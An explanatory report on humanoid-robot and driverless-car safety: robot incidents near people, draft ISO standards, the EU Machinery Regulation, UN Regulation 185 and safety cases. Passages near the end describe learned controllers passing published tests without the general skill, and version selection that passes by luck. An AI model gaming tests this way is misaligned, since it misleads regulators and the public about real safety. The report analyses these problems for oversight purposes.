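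The German company Neura Robotics has designed its 80-kilogram humanoid to control how it falls. If a knee joint stops responding, the robot first tries to recover its balance. If that fails, it collapses onto itself like a demolished building, Neura's founder told the Wall Street Journal. This should protect someone a metre away, but not a child holding the robot's leg. The robot also needs enough working joints to steer the collapse.

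Other companies avoid the problem by leaving out the legs. Dexmate, in California, puts the battery and electronics in a wheeled base, so its robots stay upright without power. Their long arms can still reach warehouse racks. This seems the better design for a flat factory floor, because ordinary emergency stops work on these robots. A robot could still tip if it braked hard while holding a heavy load high up, but engineers can calculate in advance when that would happen.

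Touch sensors are another approach. Generative Bionics, an Italian company, has covered its humanoid with a skin that detects pressure, contact and nearby objects. Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) reports that tests in a working shipyard should begin in early 2027. Such a skin may detect a trapped hand that the cameras can't see, but it would do little once the robot is falling.

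Some humanoids may make work safer by replacing people in dangerous places. Noble Machines, another California company, is developing one for mines, construction sites and other places with toxic chemicals or heavy machinery. The safety argument is persuasive where the robot works alone, because a fall there wouldn't injure anyone, but it doesn't apply to a warehouse aisle that workers still use.

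### Humanoid incidents near people

Makers of humanoid robots told the Wall Street Journal in mid-2026 that they knew of no serious injury or death caused by one. Several less serious incidents have occurred, mostly at shows. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) describes two involving the G1, a 35-kilogram model from the Chinese company Unitree. *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (Adevărul, 2026) describes two more incidents.

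| Reported | Place | What happened | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Festival in Shanxi, China | A dancing G1 hit a child with its arm | Not given |
| June 2026 | Amusement park in Xinjiang, China | A G1 hit a young boy in the abdomen with a spinning kick | Part of the show |
| September 2026 | Demonstration in China | A robot kicked the engineer operating it | Not announced |
| September 2026 | Electronics shop in Saratov, Russia | A robot kicked out towards a customer who had pushed it | Unclear |

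The robot kicked the boy in Xinjiang after he leaned in close during a martial-arts show. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said the robot was working "as intended", in which case there was no fault to repair. The robot performed its kick without checking whether anyone was in the way, and a rope around the stage would probably have prevented the accident. Lim puts the force of a G1's kick at about 100 newtons. In the Magdeburg experiments, half the adult volunteers reported pain from a blunt blow to the abdomen at 51 newtons or less. The boy reportedly had no serious injury.

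The September demonstration exposed a different weakness. Relying on a person to stop the robot is a poor safety function when that person has to stand within its reach. Khaama Press' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Engineer During Live Demonstration in China, Raising Safety Concerns* reports that the engineer was holding a remote control and the second kick knocked it out of his hands. He picked it up and regained control, and nobody was hurt.

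In the Saratov video, the robot seems to retaliate after being pushed, and two employees had to hold it. According to Adevărul, its movements could have come from a program, sensors responding to the push, or a remote operator. Infobae also describes a robot hanging from a hook in a laboratory that began flailing its arms several seconds after technicians entered a command. They disconnected it before it hurt anyone. A delay like that is dangerous because people may step closer when nothing seems to happen.

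These cases provide little evidence about learned controllers doing factory work. Most of the robots were performing for an audience, and it isn't clear how much of their behaviour came from training. The cases do show that people will approach, push or lean into a humanoid, and a safety assessment should account for this.

The makers' statement is only partly reassuring, because a maker may not hear about every injury and many humanoids have worked where nobody could get hurt. Nobody has published how many hours humanoids have worked within reach of people. The number of humanoids is growing quickly, with shipments projected to pass 50,000 in 2026.

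### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the American humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He alleges that it fired him days after he raised safety concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

Gruendel says he warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch (6-millimetre) gash in a steel refrigerator door. He also alleges that, in the same month it closed a large funding round, the company "gutted" a safety plan he had presented to prospective investors. Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* reports that Figure AI said it had dismissed him for poor performance and called his allegations falsehoods that it would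 discredit in court.

No court appears to have ruled on the allegations yet, so they aren't evidence that Figure AI's robots are unsafe. The claim about force should be fairly easy to settle because engineers can measure how hard a robot hits, but it will be harder to establish why the company dismissed Gruendel.

### The draft standards

There is no international safety standard written for walking robots in factories. BSI's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, a proposal for one, explains why existing standards don't fully cover them. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of a robot moving around. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks but excludes machines that have to balance. ISO 13482 covers service robots, but not in factories.

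The new standard, ISO 25785-1, applies to industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. This includes four-legged robots and robots that balance on wheels, but not a humanoid torso on a stable base. ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* shows that the text was a committee draft in mid-2026, the stage at which national members comment on it. ISO's expert panel expects to publish the standard by mid-2028.

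A parallel draft, ISO 26058-1, covers other industrial mobile robots except industrial trucks. In mid-2026 it was at an earlier stage, a working draft whose comment period had closed, according to ISO's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots*.

| Machine | Standard | State in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed robot arm in a factory | ISO 10218 | Published |
| Driverless forklift | ISO 3691-4 | Published |
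| Wheeled factory robot that is stable without power | ISO 26058-1 | Working draft |
| Walking or self-balancing factory robot | ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft |
| Service robot outside industry | ISO 13482 | Published |

Both drafts apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and they do not cover robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. So neither would have applied to the robots at the amusement park or in the Saratov shop. ISO 13482 may apply to robots in such places, but Prather and Keller warn that most existing robot standards assume a machine that is fixed or stable without active control.

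ISO 25785-1 will cover only the robot itself. ISO plans a second part on integrating the robot into an application, like the one ISO 10218 already has for robot arms.

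## Safety cases, certification and approval

Companies already sell walking robots, but ISO doesn't expect to publish its standard for them until 2028. From 20 January 2027, a new Machinery Regulation will govern whether each robot may work near people in the European Union. UN Regulation 185, which covers driverless cars, should take effect about ten days later. For most factory machines, the manufacturer decides whether the safety evidence is good enough, whereas under Regulation 185 a government authority decides after examining the manufacturer's evidence.

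### The EU Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, covers factory robots but not motor vehicles. EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU* (2025) explains that the law sets general health and safety requirements, and European standards supply most of the technical detail. The manufacturer checks the machine against the requirements, compiles the technical documents, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which allows sale throughout the EU.

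The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, lists six categories of machinery that an independent body must also assess. Four are mechanical, such as vehicle lifts. The other two concern safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". One covers safety components sold separately, and the other covers systems built into a machine. For a built-in system, the independent body assesses only that system.

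A trained network that stops a robot arm when a camera shows a person coming close performs a safety function. It needs independent assessment if its behaviour counts as self-evolving. A vision-language-action model (VLA) that moves the same arm performs no safety function as long as something else can stop the arm, so it stays outside both categories even if it keeps learning.

### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

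The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", and most trained networks are frozen, meaning they stop changing, before they are sold. On a narrow reading, frozen networks fall outside the two categories, because an assessor can test exactly the network that will run. The wording supports this reading, since lawmakers would not have needed to add "self-evolving" to "machine learning" if they had wanted to cover every trained network.

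The testing and certification company Intertek (2025) reads the law more broadly. It argues that a frozen network's behaviour evolved during training, and that the unpredictability regulators worry about comes from learning, whenever it happens. For example, a frozen person detector still has to respond to scenes that nobody tested.

The narrow reading fits the wording better, but Intertek is right about the hazard, because a frozen network can misjudge a scene as badly as one that keeps learning. Intertek sells the kind of assessment its reading would require, and it cites no ruling or official guidance. Unless the European Commission or a court settles the question, a manufacturer that skips the assessment takes a legal risk.

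The Commission can add categories to the list or remove them. It must consider, among other things, at least four years of accident data. But existing injury records rarely identify the software that controlled a robot, so they would be little help in deciding whether learned controllers belong on the list.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, depends partly on the same categories. It treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a machine that needs independent assessment, and adds duties on matters such as training data and human oversight. These duties would therefore usually not apply to a frozen person detector outside the Machinery Regulation's categories either. They were due to start in August 2027, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The negotiations that followed also dealt with the overlap between the Act and product laws, so the 2024 text is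 no longer a reliable guide to the start date or the overlap.

### Keeping learned components out of the safety function

Many manufacturers keep the neural network out of the safety function and leave stopping the machine to a laser scanner and a simple logic unit. Engineers can calculate a performance level for these parts from known failure rates, but they have no comparable rates for a network's misjudgements. This separation also lets developers retrain the network without a new assessment of the stop function.

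The scanner, however, measures only distance, so it doesn't prevent the arm from leaving a knife with its blade over the edge of a table or stacking a heavy box where it will later fall on someone. The manufacturer must still address these hazards, because the health and safety requirements apply to the whole machine. But no independent body has to check how well it has addressed them, so a policy as rough as the ones Fan and colleagues tested in simulated kitchens could reach a factory without outside review.

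Humanoids that need trained balancing software to stop safely can't use this arrangement, so the dispute over frozen models applies to them directly.

The United States has no equivalent procedure for workplace robots before they are sold. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no standard specifically for robots. It applies general rules, such as those on guarding machines and cutting power before maintenance, and every employer must remove recognised hazards that could kill or seriously injure workers. The American edition of ISO 10218 is voluntary. The main legal duty therefore rests with the employer, who may know much less about the controller than its manufacturer does. Inspectors often come only after a complaint or an injury.

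### What the car standards ask for

Car developers use several standards to produce and organise their evidence. The table shows how four of them apply to a car that might fail to stop for a pedestrian.

| Standard | What the developer has to do | Example of a problem it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Find hazards caused by faults in electronics and software, rate them and design against them | A camera loses power |
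| ISO 21448 | Find hazards that arise without any fault, and look for the conditions that trigger them | Low sun hides the pedestrian |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Set safety requirements for a trained component and its data, and argue that it meets them | The training images show too few wheelchair users |
| UL 4600 | Build a safety case for the whole vehicle, its surroundings and the company's processes | Nobody has shown that the remaining risks are acceptable together |

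ISO 26262 grades hazards from A to D by severity, exposure and the chance of preventing harm, much as ISO 13849 does for safety functions in factories. A driverless car has no driver to correct a fault, so the same fault can get a stricter grade than in an ordinary car.

*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* calls ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 insufficient for highly automated cars. It recommends adding UL 4600 and ISO 5083, a standard on designing and testing automated driving systems. UL 4600 sets no maximum crash rate. The developer has to propose an acceptable level of risk and justify it, so a complete safety case can still rest on a poorly chosen level.

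### The steps of Regulation 185 and GTR 26

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26), which have matching technical requirements. According to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on company procedures, safety cases and monitoring than on tests with fixed pass marks.

The manufacturer first needs a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and handling hazards from development until the cars leave service. Auditors from inside and outside the company check it periodically. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the authority would verify, for example, that the company has defined who governs safety and how it involves its staff. Such an audit might have exposed the poor oversight that investigators found at Uber after the death in Tempe. But confirming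 that a procedure exists is easier than confirming that engineers follow it under pressure to launch.

The manufacturer writes a safety case, a set of claims about the car with arguments and evidence for each. The evidence must come from simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. A late amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs requires manufacturers to document each simulation's purpose and limits. Authorities can ask for demonstrations or further tests, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an account of the draft by the law firm Sidley.

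Cars must also record safety-related data, protect the recordings against tampering and make them available in standard formats. This should help investigators, who in the Cruise case depended heavily on what the company chose to show them. They will still depend partly on the manufacturer, which has to supply information for interpreting the data.

After release, the manufacturer monitors the fleet. It must notify the authority promptly of critical events, follow up with reports on critical and other significant events, and report periodically on wider trends. It must also update its list of hazards with what it learns. Approval therefore relies mainly on proofs and tests, whose conclusions fleet statistics and investigations can later confirm or overturn.

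The draft also included direct rules of behaviour. One required the car to remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent directed it to move. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 would have broken this rule.

### Where the rules apply

The United Nations notified member countries of Regulation 185 on 30 July 2026, which began a six-month objection period, so the regulation should enter into force around 30 January 2027. Countries that apply the regulation recognise one another's approvals (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). GTR 26 has been on the UN's register since June but has no legal force in a country until that country writes it into its own law.

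The European Union voted for GTR 26, and Inside Global Tech expected the EU to adopt Regulation 185 into its approval system soon afterwards. The EU has approved fully automated vehicles under its own rules since 2022, for service in set areas, travel on fixed routes and parking. Those rules limited each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year, according to Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that the limit ended in March 2026 for automated valet parking. Vehicle approval alone doesn't allow a taxi service, because member states still regulate traffic and local transport.

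The United States also voted for GTR 26. Under the treaty, it should now begin a process to adopt some or all of the text, or explain in writing why it can't, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Sidley thinks the country almost certainly won't copy the text into law. American vehicle standards must be objective and measurable, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles. On 31 July 2026 NHTSA instead began consulting on new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety management and safety cases. The consultation runs for a year, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

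China has gone further towards binding rules. Its delegate said in January that a national regulation would build on the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions. In June, China voted for the final text and told the forum it was willing to implement the GTR.

| Machine | Who decides before use | What outsiders must examine first |
|---|---|---|
| Factory robot in the EU | Manufacturer | Only self-evolving safety functions |
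| Factory robot in the US | Employer | Usually nothing |
| Driverless car under Regulation 185 | Approval authority | Safety management, safety case and test evidence |
| Driverless car under US federal law | Manufacturer | Nothing, though some states require permits |

The difference in how robots and cars are approved partly reflects who faces the danger. A factory can fence off a robot and train the few people who go near it, while pedestrians cannot choose which cars use the street. This reasoning becomes weaker as more robots work outside fences.

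### A safety case for one claim

According to HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023), a safety case report defines the vehicle and its use, presents the hazard analysis and test results, and describes the company's safety management. It must also include an argument that this evidence is complete enough to support the overall claim.

One example of a safety claim is that a car yields to pedestrians at marked crossings on city streets, where it drives at up to 12 m/s (43 km/h). The figures below are invented.

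| Part of the claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects the pedestrian at least 30 metres before the crossing | Two types of sensor cover the area | No misses in 6,000 recorded encounters |
| The car recognises that the pedestrian wants to cross | A trained network predicts this from posture and movement | No errors in 600 recorded encounters |
| The car stops before the crossing | 30 metres is enough for gentle braking | A calculation, and 300 track tests without an overrun |

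The last part is the strongest, although it has the fewest tests. On their own, 300 successful tests would show only that the failure rate is at most 1%, with 95% confidence. But engineers can also calculate the stopping distance. A car travelling at 12 m/s that reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 3 m/s² needs 6 + 24 = 30 metres to stop. If its brakes can deliver 5 m/s² on a wet road, it can stop in about 20 metres. Engineers therefore have reason to expect success in cases they didn't test, and they use the track tests to check the values in the calculation.

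No such calculation exists for the two trained networks, so the test counts are the only evidence for them. At 95% confidence, the detector could miss up to one pedestrian in 2,000, and the predictor could misjudge up to one in 200. The evidence is weakest for the predictor, and even its 600 correct answers are uncertain, because human reviewers had to decide from each recording whether the person wanted to cross.

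Another thousand track tests would not help with the predictor. More recordings would, but the developer could also make the car yield to anyone within a metre of the kerb at a crossing. The safety case would then depend on measuring people's positions rather than predicting their intentions. The drawback is that the car would sometimes stop for people waiting for a bus.

The argument also depends on no other part of the software overriding the car's decision to yield, and none of the counts would reveal this gap. Such an override sent Waymo's cars past stopped school buses. The developer would need to add a fourth part to the claim to cover these conflicts, with its own evidence.

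Monitoring after release can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose the company uses its cars' own logs to count how often they fail to yield. A pedestrian whom the software missed won't appear in the logs, so the count will omit the worst failures. To find them, people would have to review a random sample of the video, or a separate system would have to look for missed pedestrians.

HORIBA MIRA proposed separate reports from the manufacturer and the company operating the service. The training of remote assistants belongs in the operator's report. A safety case limited to the car would not cover mistakes like the remote assistant's wrong answer about the school bus in Austin.

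### Whether anyone can check the case

In a safety case, the manufacturer chooses the claims, runs most of the tests and writes the argument. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, warned NHTSA that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" if the United States adopted them without independent assessment. It also wanted objective criteria for comparing a car with a competent and careful human driver.

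The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, made a similar complaint about the criteria but drew a different conclusion. Although it supported GTR 26, it objected that the regulation sets no measurable benchmark for the human driver and doesn't define how much testing is enough. It argued that outside testers may lack the technical capacity to assess an ADS across complex situations, and favoured the American system of self-certification.

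If the alliance is right that assessors lack capacity, that is a reason to train and equip them. Leaving the judgement to manufacturers would remove the outside check. The shortage may be real. GlobalAutoRegs reports that governments discussing the replacement of physical vehicle tests with virtual ones haven't settled what qualifications authorities and their technical services need. Because countries recognise one another's approvals, a mistake by one poorly equipped authority could put unsafe cars on the roads of many others.

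End-to-end systems will be especially hard to assess. Outsiders can see little of how such a system reaches a decision, and they may be unable to reproduce that decision after an accident. For these reasons, Japan proposed in October 2026 that the UN group study whether end-to-end systems need specific requirements. The first step in the proposal is to list the issues, so new requirements are probably not coming soon.

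Fixed tests with pass marks are an alternative that any competent laboratory could run, but developers can train for a published test, and a learned controller may pass it without acquiring the general skill. Autoware, for example, would have passed a test made up only of marked crosswalks, although it usually hit pedestrians who crossed elsewhere. The UN rules avoid this problem by requiring an argument about the whole operational design domain.

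Authorities could get some benefits of both approaches by choosing scenarios at random from a large set and keeping the choice secret until the test. If a car fails 10% of the scenarios, 30 random tests have a 96% chance of producing at least one failure. If it fails 1%, the chance is only 26%. Surprise tests can therefore expose a badly mistaken safety case but can't replace the evidence on rare failures. Regulation 185 lets authorities run tests to confirm a manufacturer's evidence. How independent this check is will depend largely on how many tests they run and how unpredictable the tests are.

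### What a software update does to an approval

Under the EU's 2022 rules, the manufacturer gives the software relevant to the approval an identification number, which the European Commission defines as part of the approval procedure. If an update changes something the approval depends on, the manufacturer must ask the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one. Changing the map colour on the passenger screen wouldn't require a request. A separate regulation, UN Regulation No. 156, covers how manufacturers manage updates. In September 2026, the responsible working party adopted amendments to its provisions on software identification and updates.

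Relevant changes are hard to identify in a learned controller, because retraining a network to recognise road cones better can also alter how it responds to cyclists. An assessor could easily have missed that Waymo's August 2025 release would change how its cars behaved around school buses. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN group has left system updates and their thresholds for a later revision, so authorities may differ on how large a change must be before they review a system again.

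In the crossing example, an update to the networks would not change the braking calculation, but the developer would have to repeat the tests of detection and prediction. Running the new software on the old recordings is easy, but the results become less informative each time because developers keep the versions that pass. A predictor that misjudges one pedestrian in 200 has about a 5% chance of getting all 600 cases right. If developers try 20 such versions with unrelated errors, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass by luck. They therefore need recordings that nobody has used to choose between versions.

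Frequent software updates also make fleet statistics less useful. At Waymo's early-2026 mileage, a version that stayed in use for six weeks would cover about 24 million miles, far short of the 136 million needed to compare its fatal crash rate with that of human drivers. Anyone making a claim about deaths therefore has to assume that older versions' results still apply. An authority could ask the manufacturer to justify this assumption for each major update.

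The United States has no federal approval process for self-driving cars, so a company can install new software across its fleet without asking NHTSA first. This lets companies repair faults within days, but several of Waymo's remedies failed, and no federal authority had to check them before the cars continued driving.

In a factory, a retrained robot may pick up heavier objects or sharper tools than the risk assessment assumed. The Machinery Regulation defines a "substantial modification" as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer didn't plan and that creates a new hazard or raises a risk enough to require further protection. A company that makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. A factory that retrains a robot arm to handle knives could therefore become responsible for certifying it.
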